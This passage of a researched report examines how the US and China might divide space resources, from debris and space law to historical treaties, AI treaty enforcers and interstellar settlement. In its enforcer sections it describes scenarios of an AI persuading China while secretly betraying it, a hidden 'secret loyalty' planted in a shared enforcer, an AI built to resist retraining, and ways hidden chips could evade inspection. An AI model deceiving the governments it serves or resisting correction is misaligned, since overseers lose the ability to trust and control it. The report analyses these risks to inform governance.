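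Deliberate debris could be much worse. If E were 10, a rival would have to launch about 15,000 rockets for an even chance of getting one through. Moorhouse estimates that raising E to 10 would take 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains, but his formula gives about 60,000. The world launched some 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024. Launching 60,000 tonnes would cost $60 billion at roughly $1,000 a kilogram, or between $1 billion and $2 billion in 15 years if launch costs keep falling at their recent rate.

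These estimates assume that every grain is the ideal size and destroys whatever it hits, and Moorhouse thinks the real amount would be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Rockets could also carry shields like the International Space Station's, which have a thin outer layer that shatters small fragments before they reach the main wall. If similar shields stopped 99% of the grains, E would fall from 10 to 0.1 and nine rockets in ten would get through.

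A bloc that wanted space for itself would first have to send out machines that could survive and multiply without help from Earth, and then block other states from following. Those states could bomb its launch sites, launch their own craft before debris blocked the way, or form a coalition against it. Their craft would only need to disrupt the bloc's industry in space, not build a rival one. Moorhouse adds that a bloc strong enough to withstand all this could probably have taken over the Earth directly.

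Launching the debris from a base on the Moon would be harder to stop, but loose Moon rock wouldn't settle into low Earth orbit unless something slowed it down. Slowing it with repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, and most of the grains would be lost on the way. Moorhouse concludes that debris is unlikely to block access to space, although it could wreck a great many satellites.

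He suspects better methods exist. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, he notes that armed forces have probably already considered how to stop nuclear missiles while their engines are still burning. Such weapons might also stop rockets bound for the asteroids. America's planned Golden Dome missile defence includes interceptors in orbit, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the design to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan of the 1980s which would have put each interceptor inside a small satellite with its own sensor. The plan needed far more launches than the rockets of the time could easily provide, but this is less of an obstacle now.

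Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states with such weapons could deny everyone else access to space, much as dominant navies once controlled trade routes. The United States is the most likely to do this. According to a November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. The summary lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites as ways rivals might respond.

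The ability to block launches could affect a negotiated division even if it were never used. In the bargaining models, each side's share depends on what it would get without a deal, so China would have to settle for less if it expected to be confined to Earth. It would also have a reason to strike before the interceptors were ready.

### Whether a head start would open up

The formula produces lopsided shares only when one bloc starts many doublings ahead of the other. The reader who worked out the 47 doublings doubts that this would happen, because any bloc with self-replicating industry would know how much it would lose by waiting a year, and so would not wait. The reader compares such a wait to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. If anything, a century is too short, because a year's wait would mean missing twelve doublings, which would take 360 years at the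 recent pace of economic growth.

The researcher answers that blocs might choose different priorities. Several might be fighting for survival on Earth with nothing to spare for space, while another makes an enormous investment that its rivals consider reckless. An asteroid-mining company might already have most of the equipment in place and switch to making collectors, perhaps five years before anyone else.

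That would be easier in secret. Collectors millimetres thick would be nearly invisible from Earth if edge-on to it, and a bloc could work on the far side of the Sun or claim that the panels were there to power a mine. But the researcher gives such a deception only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. A rival with telescopes elsewhere in the solar system would have a much better view. At one doubling every eight months, though, even two unnoticed years would give the bloc an eightfold lead.

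Another reader objects that the technology is too immature for a secret programme. Nobody has built a self-replicating factory in space, and the people working on its parts are scattered and short of money. This reader compares them to medieval blacksmiths trying to build a modern battery factory. Closing the gap quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, and everyone would notice it. Superintelligence might shorten the work, but it would still have to test machines in space, where radiation is strong and there are no repair crews.

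Cheap launches will probably come sooner. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that computers in orbit could compete with those on the ground once launching a kilogram costs around $100. It costs $1,000 today, and if the price fell 23% a year, as Moorhouse estimates, it would reach $100 in about nine years. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to build large solar-powered structures in orbit by the mid-2030s, even if no government is considering a swarm.

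Responding to the three-stage theory, Davidson currently guesses that economies could grow so much on Earth that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. The researcher replies that no economy on Earth could match even a small part of a swarm, so a weaker bloc could overtake the leader by turning to space first. The researcher concedes, however, that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat a bloc that had a swarm but less capable AI.

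The most likely way for one rival to take everything depends on a fairly narrow set of conditions. Both blocs would have to survive the first stage, and then one would have to get self-replicating industry working in space many doublings before the other could copy or stop it. A nine-month lead would give the leader little more than twice its rival's industrial capacity if doublings take eight months, but 512 times as much if they take one month. Nobody knows which doubling time is closer to the truth.

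### What space law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. The ban covers appropriation by use or occupation as well as by formal claim. Read broadly, it would prohibit any bloc from taking most of the Sun's light.

In practice, states have read it more narrowly. The Artemis Accords, like the American law of 2015 and the laws that followed it, distinguish owning resources from owning the place they came from. The Accords also add safety zones, where countries are supposed to avoid interfering with one another's work. American and Japanese spacecraft have already brought back material from asteroids, and few people objected when the two countries treated it as theirs.

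China and Russia have not joined the Accords. They are planning an International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole, with a basic version due around 2035. NASA's Artemis II mission carried a crew around the Moon in April 2026. The consultancy AlixPartners (2026) expects an American landing in 2028 at the earliest, while China aims to land people by 2030. Both programmes concentrate on the south pole, where there is probably ice, so the two sides may have to work out practical rules for sharing a small area long before either could build a swarm.

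The United States and China aren't well placed to cooperate in space. American law restricts NASA's cooperation with China, and the law firm Akin Gump's newsletter *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update, March 9, 2026* reports that American lawmakers want NASA to review its partnerships with countries that host Chinese space facilities. Their main example is a Chinese deep-space tracking station in Argentina.

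Neither the treaty nor the Accords cover anything on the scale of a swarm. The distinction between a place and the material from it makes sense for a mine, but if a bloc dismantled an asteroid completely, it would own all the material and there would be no place left. Collectors are spacecraft, and under the treaty a state keeps control of whatever it launches, so a bloc could fill the best orbits around the Sun without claiming any of them. A United Nations agency coordinates positions and radio frequencies for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, but nobody does this for orbits around the Sun.

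The rules for companies are also uncertain. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty refers to national appropriation. States must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, but Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. The United States is still working out how to authorise new kinds of activity, and Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update, April 6, 2026* (2026) lists a revised proposal for this from the Office of Space Commerce.

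The Outer Space Treaty also leaves room for a bloc to shut out a rival. A bloc must consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, such as shading another's solar collectors, but the other side has no veto. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional interceptors.

A leading state could also withdraw from the treaty, as any party may on one year's notice. Industry that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in that year. If the state stayed in the treaty but broke its rules, no court could force it to give anything back. States have mostly kept to the treaty since 1967, but so far none of them could have gained much by breaking it. In a race for the Sun's energy, the treaty might be most useful for giving other states an agreed moment to object while they could still do something about it.

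Forethought suggests agreeing on restrictions before anyone knows who will lead. The restrictions could ban anyone from owning more than a certain quantity of resources, or require many countries to approve large claims. They might be easier to accept if they took effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Negotiators would have to define the economic trigger carefully, because Brookings puts the global space economy at $613 billion in 2025, which is already about half of 1% of world output. That figure includes a great deal of business on the ground and no asteroid mining, so a trigger based on industry beyond Earth's orbit would work better. It would have to come early, because a swarm that doubled every eight months would grow from a thousandth of its full size to completion in less than seven years.

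## Making a division binding

A bloc could agree to limits like these and break them later, because no court or army can force a great power to comply. States have divided unexplored territory without an enforcer before, with mixed results. AI might provide the enforcement those agreements lacked, and a few writers have tried to work out how.

### Divisions without an enforcer

In 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Portugal and Castile signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. It drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and assigned new lands east of the line to Portugal and those west of it to Castile, the kingdom at the core of what became Spain. Neither side knew what lands it would get. Portugal's first recorded landing in Brazil, part of which lay on its side of the line, came six years later.

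Nobody could say exactly where the line ran. The treaty didn't specify which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from or how long a league was, and sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude at sea until the 18th century. The two crowns agreed to send a joint expedition to fix the line but never sent it. Experts' estimates of the line's position differed by several degrees of longitude, each about 110 kilometres at the equator.

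The treaty also set no boundary on the far side of the world. This began to matter in 1521, when Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia. Both crowns claimed them, and a conference of experts in 1524 couldn't decide who was right. Under the Treaty of Zaragoza in 1529, Charles V of Spain, who needed money for a war, gave up his claim for 350,000 ducats, and the crowns set a second line 17 degrees east of the islands. Charles could have cancelled the sale by repaying the money, but never did. Later measurements showed that the Moluccas were in Portugal's half of the globe.

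Each crown ignored the lines where the other could do little to stop it. Spain began to colonise the Philippines in 1565, although they were on Portugal's side of the Zaragoza line. Portuguese settlers spread far west of the Tordesillas line in South America. In 1750 the two crowns dropped the old line and agreed on a border that mostly followed who already occupied what.

The division between Portugal and Castile worked best while their main interests lay in opposite directions, with Portugal sailing around Africa to India and Castile settling the lands Columbus had found. Other powers never accepted it. Francis I of France is supposed to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of his share of the world. John Cabot sailed to North America for England in 1497, Jacques Cartier explored Canada for France from 1534, and the Dutch took a Portuguese fort in the Moluccas in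 1605. Portugal and Castile could enforce the division against these powers only as far as their navies allowed. An American and Chinese division of space would have the same weakness if a third bloc could launch probes that neither of them could stop.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left ownership unsettled. Seven states had claimed parts of the continent by then, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentine forces had fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing but reserved the right to do so later. Under Article IV, no state gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's, and no state may make a new one. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, so it gains no legal advantage by building more bases. The treaty also bans military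 bases and weapons tests, and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted for more than 60 years, even through the 1982 war between Argentina and Britain over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area. But the parties gave up little by showing restraint, since nobody could make much money on a continent covered in ice. When mining began to look feasible in the 1980s, the parties negotiated rules for it, then changed their minds and agreed in 1991 to ban it. From 2048, any of the main parties can call for a review of the ban.

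A similar freeze could work in space while nobody can exploit distant resources. Once a bloc had self-replicating industry, its machines would give it physical control of an asteroid or a star whether or not anyone recognised its title, and it would give up a great deal by holding back. A dividing line makes restraint more attractive by giving each side something to keep, but the parties must agree where it runs and keep everyone else out.

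### The argument for an AI enforcer

Political scientists call the danger of war between a rising power and an established one a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested that AI could end such traps. A researcher who developed his idea in a 2026 essay thinks that competition for control of the future could plausibly end with one actor dominating the rest or with the rivals making a deal. In both cases, one AI system would end up holding hard power everywhere. It wouldn't die and would have no outside rivals, so it could keep that power forever.

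According to the essay, people underrate the chance of a deal because states have never made one like it. Armies are expensive, and rivals would all be better off if they all disbanded them, but the commitment problem stops any of them from disarming first. Within a country, people can sign contracts with strangers because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. States have sometimes created an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they handed hard power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution that much. An AI in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

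The deal works only if AIs can construct it and humans trust those AIs. The essay discusses several ways it could fail.

Leaders might forbid their AIs to bargain, but the leaders could still negotiate directly or use other AIs. A ban would therefore matter only if a country had already used the same technology to bind itself never to make deals. Conflicting goals are less of an obstacle, because the parties could hold a lottery unless one of them values its rival's losses for their own sake.

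Verification is harder. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, one side could subtly sabotage an AI that both had trained, and every method of checking must itself be checked. The author argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. AIs could inspect each other's weights, keep them in joint custody, or train a successor together, none of which human negotiators can do with their own minds. The author guesses that this would be enough but isn't confident.

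The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how much verification is enough. Suppose two blocs would split space 70–30 under a treaty and could expect the equivalent of 60% and 20% from a war. Assume also that a bloc that signs a rigged treaty gets nothing. The stronger bloc should sign if it puts the chance of a rigged treaty below about 14%, since an 86% chance of 70% is worth about 60%. The weaker bloc should sign if it puts the chance below a third.

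Parties that care only about galaxies would be far harder to satisfy. If they would lose only 300 galaxies in a war, because of a century's delay, the stronger bloc would gain about 150 by signing but would risk 14 billion. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of betrayal is greater than about one in 90 million. The enforcer would also have to keep working. With a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

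The author expects leaders to rely on AI to run their armies and economies long before any deal. These AIs would negotiate the terms and explain why the deal was better than the alternative. This makes leaders likely to agree, whether or not they should. In *AI 2027*, Beijing accepts the 2028 treaty for these reasons, but the AI that recommends it has betrayed China.

According to the essay, a division could begin with small agreements rather than one grand bargain. These could lead to more comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because anyone who found an acceptable settlement would want to make it permanent rather than leave the balance of power open to challenge. Past arms control has been slower and less permanent. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that the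 START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but that tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Because none of these agreements had an enforcer, they are weak evidence about what would happen once one existed, but better evidence about the years before that, when small agreements would have to survive on goodwill and inspections.

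One reader objects that higher stakes could make each side so afraid of ending up with nothing that it attacks. In the bargaining models, higher stakes alone don't cause war, but rapid shifts in power can, and the essay's author accepts that AI will make such shifts worse. Another reader is more hopeful and thinks deals would reduce the chance of a colonisation race that uses up the resources of space, as in Hanson's model.

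The essay also warns that the leaders of the major powers could use such a deal to expropriate everyone else. France and the Netherlands could send ships across the Tordesillas line, but states left out of this settlement would face an enforcer that controlled nearly all the world's hard power.

### How Consensus-1 would work

*AI 2027* describes such an enforcer in some detail. The American and Chinese AIs that design it don't trust each other at all, so Kokotajlo and colleagues have them proceed as follows:

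1. The two AIs jointly design a new one, Consensus-1. Its duty to enforce the treaty takes priority over any later order and any attempt to retrain it.
2. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show signs of tampering. Both countries convert their chip factories to make them.
3. Each country replaces its old chips in stages, timed so that both will finish at about the same time and neither can gain an advantage by backing out.
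4. Each uses standard international monitoring methods to confirm that the other is complying.

Chip replacement begins in August 2028 and is supposed to take several months. By October, the new chips make up a significant minority of the total.

The countries don't have to find every old chip. Once a supermajority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat the machines running Consensus-1 in its own.

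A simple calculation shows how the balance would change. In the scenario, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 12%. Suppose that strength depends only on computing power and that both countries replace their chips at the same rate. If America decided to break the treaty, it could use only its old chips, and it would face China's remaining old chips plus all the chips running Consensus-1, including those on American soil.

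| Chips replaced in each country | Computing power on America's side | Computing power against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 12 |
| 20% | 56 | 26 |
| 41% | 41 | 41 |
| 60% | 28 | 54 |
| 80% | 14 | 68 |

America would keep its advantage until about 41% of the chips had been replaced. That advantage would never be greater than on the day before the replacement began, so the process would give America no new reason to attack. China would be outmatched throughout. This fits Powell's finding that parties should shift military power in small steps. Military strength also depends on weapons, factories and power plants. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the countries could replace the most important chips first, so that cheating would hurt the cheater sooner.

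A comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes how Consensus-1 might enforce the three-way split in the 2026 variant. Consensus-1 would stop Deep-2 and Agent-4 from using more than their shares, and send robotic police after anyone who broke the treaty by extracting resources. People could trade what remained through companies and markets.

### Agreements that rely on inspection

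Two other proposals keep AI under human inspection instead of putting an AI in charge. Both could keep the balance of power steady while governments worked out how to divide space, though neither proposal divides it. They also deal with the same problem of how enemies can check up on each other.

The AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind the plan, told Axios that superintelligence should take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year (*First look*, 2026). In *AI 2040*, the two governments start by controlling chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and all are in America, China or countries that depend closely on one of them. The governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they did.

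They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can generate, which makes them hard to hide. Sales records would help to trace the others. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips. They would move these to licensed data centres, where equipment that both sides had checked would monitor what the chips were doing. Other countries would join in return for AI services and a share of the wealth.

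MIRI wants a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI from advancing until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. They would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

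- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and the coalition monitors them;
- below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The ban would have covered many existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. To enforce the limits, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

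| | Consensus-1 | *AI 2040* | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each country gives up | Control of most of its chips | Secrecy and the freedom to race | Training new frontier models |
| Who enforces the deal | An AI that both sides designed | The two governments, until about 2040 | A coalition led by the two governments |
| Chips that escape control | A minority | About 1.5% | Small clusters, plus any that nobody finds |
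| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | A decade or two | Until superintelligence is safe |

### Where each design is weakest

Sabotage would do the most damage to Consensus-1, the shared system. If one of its designers were better at hiding flaws than the other was at finding them, that designer could build in a secret loyalty and take control of both countries' chips at once. Human inspectors couldn't be relied on to notice. Scher and colleagues explain that AI companies don't write a model's goals line by line, and nobody can adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both governments miss such a deception.

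Less is at stake if an inspection scheme fails. A faulty sensor might hide a banned project, but it wouldn't control an army, and human inspectors could still visit the building. Scher and colleagues also let the United States and China each run their own checks, so that neither has to rely on a shared system. This makes inspectors more likely to learn secrets they aren't supposed to know, which Scher and colleagues accept as one of the drawbacks of their proposal.

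Hidden computing power matters more to the inspection schemes, because they must stop cheats from building something dangerous rather than just outnumber them. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country using the missing 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan must achieve its aims within that time.

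The same percentage would also let America hide more computing power than China. If each country hid 1.5% of its chips, Epoch AI's estimates imply that America's hidden chips would be about seven times as powerful as China's. America's hidden chips would also have about a ninth as much computing power as all of China's chips combined. China would therefore have good reason to demand a limit on the amount of hidden computing power rather than on the percentage.

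MIRI's limit on small clusters is much tighter. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a permitted cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training computation. But if someone could link a hundred such clusters efficiently, they could reach it in about a week. Inspectors would therefore need to find large clusters and also keep small ones from working together.

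Better algorithms would weaken both schemes. Suppose they cut the number of chips needed to train a given AI to a third every year. After four years, the hidden 1.5% could do slightly more than all the world's chips could at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. Such research is harder to police than chips, because a few people can come up with a new idea without using much electricity.

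Consensus-1 could tolerate far more hidden chips, but only if the outcome depended on how many chips each side had. A small secret cluster might still defeat it by running a much more capable AI or designing a biological weapon.

Leaders who don't trust their AIs could accept MIRI's agreement, because it aims to stop before anyone has to trust a machine with that much power. They could also accept the early stages of *AI 2040*, in which guards and monitors keep AIs confined to secure data centres. In its later stages, around 2040, governments would hand control of their nuclear weapons to AIs, partly because treaties between humans tend to break down. Consensus-1 would require that much trust in AIs within months.

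*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how hard that might be. In December 2027 the two governments consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Both have been working on technology to check compliance, but they choose none of these options, because neither wants to be seen as giving in and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. Seven months later, they agree to replace nearly all their chips. By then each has an AI that makes a persuasive case for the treaty, public opinion favours a deal, and the pace of change frightens everyone. This reversal is plausible, but it depends heavily on arguments from AIs that at least one government should not have believed.

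Timing is a problem for all three. Replacing the chips takes only months in *AI 2027*, but AI research was already running at 200 times normal speed before superintelligence arrived. Four months at that rate equals about 67 years of ordinary progress. In the calculation above, each side's strength stayed the same, but a breakthrough partway through could tempt one of them to attack after all.

*AI 2040* would slow AI progress first, which gives diplomats more time but also gives the agreement longer to collapse. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and once a university computer could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find everyone who might cheat. Scher and colleagues share this concern and add that any delay in signing would make their agreement harder to enforce. They think their proposal would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but that advances in AI could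 weaken it.

An AI enforcer also can't help until it is trustworthy, and power may shift fastest while AIs are still becoming trustworthy. The declining bloc would then have the strongest reason to attack just before a solution existed. Inspections could get the blocs through that period if they started early enough. But a division of space could last for billions of years, and no one can expect rival governments to keep admitting each other's inspectors for that long. The blocs would probably still need something like Consensus-1 eventually.

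### What exists in late 2026

The inspection schemes are closest to existing practice. A few firms still control the supply of advanced chips, and Alexander notes that governments already restrict who can buy them. The equipment to monitor data centres doesn't exist yet. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, expects the work to take one or two years.

Consensus-1 is much further away. It would need chips that run only one approved AI and can't be secretly altered, and an AI that stays loyal to a treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Engineers can test the chips by trying to break them, but no existing test can prove that an AI with control of most of the world's weapons would still obey the treaty a century later.

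Diplomacy has begun on a much smaller scale. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). A few days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

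President Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the term's use in the title of the talks doesn't mean they concern machines smarter than any human.

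Some people compared the U.S.-China AI safety channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

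US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech in New York that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, and that they would compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has promised to slow down.

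The next round of talks was due in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), suggested that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article still listed the talks as planned for November.

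Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), it lists three possible topics:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't;
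- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and bring in more countries.

The second topic raises a small version of the enforcement problem, because a government would have to admit that one of its own AIs had escaped or gone wrong. An agreement on reporting could lead to agreements on inspection, as the argument for an AI enforcer implies. But the published plans don't include inspections of data centres, limits on training or any division of resources in space.

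## Keeping boundaries between stars and galaxies

A treaty-enforcing AI could police the solar system, where messages take hours, but it couldn't police other galaxies from there. If the United States and China divided the stars and sent out probes, the settlements those probes founded would have to respect the division for billions of years, mostly without hearing from Earth. The travel times follow from well-tested physics, but the claims about how settlers would behave and fight come from models and conjecture, and physicists disagree about some of the worst dangers.

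### Why punishment would come too late

Empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes this observation from Kevin Kohler and adds that nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

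If a settlement in Andromeda conquered its neighbour, Earth would find out 2.5 million years later, and any force Earth sent would take at least as long to arrive. Closer settlements could respond sooner, but Forethought expects each of them to stay out of the conflict and strengthen its own defences, because punishing an aggressor takes resources and no settlement is clearly responsible for doing it.

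Delayed punishment might still deter an attack if it were certain. A bloc that expects a galaxy to stay useful for ten billion years gains only 0.05% of the galaxy's value by holding it illegally for five million, so a certain loss afterwards would still deter it. But the loss is far from certain, because the aggressor has five million years to fortify. The society that eventually faces punishment may also have little in common with the one that attacked, and some crimes can't be undone.

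Trade has the same weakness. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on what Andy values, and Andy agrees to run computer copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to find out.

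### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest treaty would divide space with a plane through the Earth and give each bloc one side. Only the galaxies near the plane would have foreign neighbours. But galaxies typically move at a few hundred kilometres a second relative to the general expansion, which adds up to about a million light years in a billion years. Roughly 1.8 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within a million light years of any such plane, so the blocs would have to agree whether ownership follows the galaxy or the place. A plane would fail much sooner inside the Milky Way. The Sun circles the galaxy in about 230 million years and stars closer to the centre take less time, so the two blocs' stars would soon be mixed together.

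The blocs could instead assign galaxies one by one, by taking turns or drawing lots. Ownership would then be clear wherever a galaxy drifted. A list of galaxies would be hard to compile, because telescopes show distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and some will have merged by the time a probe arrives. Assigning galaxies this way would also scatter each bloc's holdings among its rival's, so nearly every galaxy would have a foreign neighbour.

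A rule that whoever arrives first owns the galaxy would need no map at all, but it would start a race. A probe's kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the probe's mass, v is its speed and c is the speed of light. The table shows a journey of a billion light years, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Speed | Arrives after a light signal by | Kinetic energy per kilogram |
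|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 111 million years | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 0.99c | 10.1 million years | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 0.999c | 1.0 million years | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| 0.9999c | 0.1 million years | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules |

A probe at 0.999c arrives about 9 million years before one at 0.99c, but needs about 3.5 times the energy. A head start matters far less than it does in the race for the Sun's energy. Over this distance, a rival that launched nine months late could catch up by flying less than one part in a billion faster. A bloc that had fallen behind at home could still win the distant galaxies if it built slightly better probes.

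Each nine added to a probe's speed, as in going from 0.99c to 0.999c, takes roughly three times as much energy and saves a tenth as much time as the nine before it. A racer may keep adding them anyway, because it only needs to beat its rival. It is unclear how much energy this would waste. Sending a one-tonne probe to every reachable galaxy would take about 8 hours of the Sun's output at 0.99c, 27 hours at 0.999c, and a year at 0.99999999c, assuming perfect efficiency and no fuel for slowing down. Fuel for braking could multiply these figures many times, but the Sun will shine for billions of years, so the first launch need not waste much of its energy, though settlers might waste far more after they arrive.

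### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who spread from star to star. A colony lands, grows for a while and launches "seeds" towards stars further out. Nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so the first seed to land takes the star. The average speed of a line of settlers is

w = x / (s + x/v)

where x is the length of each hop, v is the speed of the seeds and s is the time spent at each stop. With hops of ten light years and stops of ten years, seeds at 0.99c give an average speed of 0.498c. Raising their speed to 0.999c barely helps, since the average rises only to 0.500c. Halving the stop raises it to 0.66c. Settlers who want to stay in front must therefore leave each star as soon as they can.

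Colonies also need at least one seed to survive each hop. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives, N/A must be at least 1. Hanson shows that at the front, N/A is exactly 1. If colonies there regularly founded two successors each, some could launch earlier with fewer seeds and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. So frontier colonies put everything into launching seeds, though dust or radiation destroys nearly all of them on the way. Tougher seeds greatly reduce the number needed. If a colony needs a trillion ordinary seeds to get one through, it would need only a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

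This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. Whatever their aims, settlers who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and the descendants of the fastest settlers take the stars ahead. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In two of the cases he analysed, though, settlers do best to wait until growth at home has slowed before they leave.

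The model applies only if settlers have varied or changeable values, are free to act on them, and go through enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, points out that long-range settlement involves few generations, so the pressures might lead to different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* summarises Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to launch probes to other galaxies straight from the solar system. Each probe's copies would then settle the stars of its galaxy, so spreading between galaxies would take only one generation. Crossing a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way in hops of ten light years could still take 10,000 generations.

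Settlers with other goals could also copy the racers at first. A bloc that wanted to fill its galaxies with happy people could send out probes as austere as its rival's and start building societies once the frontier had passed. It would lose little by waiting, provided its machines kept their original aims through all those generations.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Two blocs that controlled their own settlers and respected a border would already have coordinated a good deal. Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list in 1998 that competing regions would need to race only at their borders and might leave their interiors almost untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work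 out a model. If Dai was right, a division by direction would waste much less than scattered holdings, because it leaves each bloc a large interior.

### Whether attackers or defenders would win

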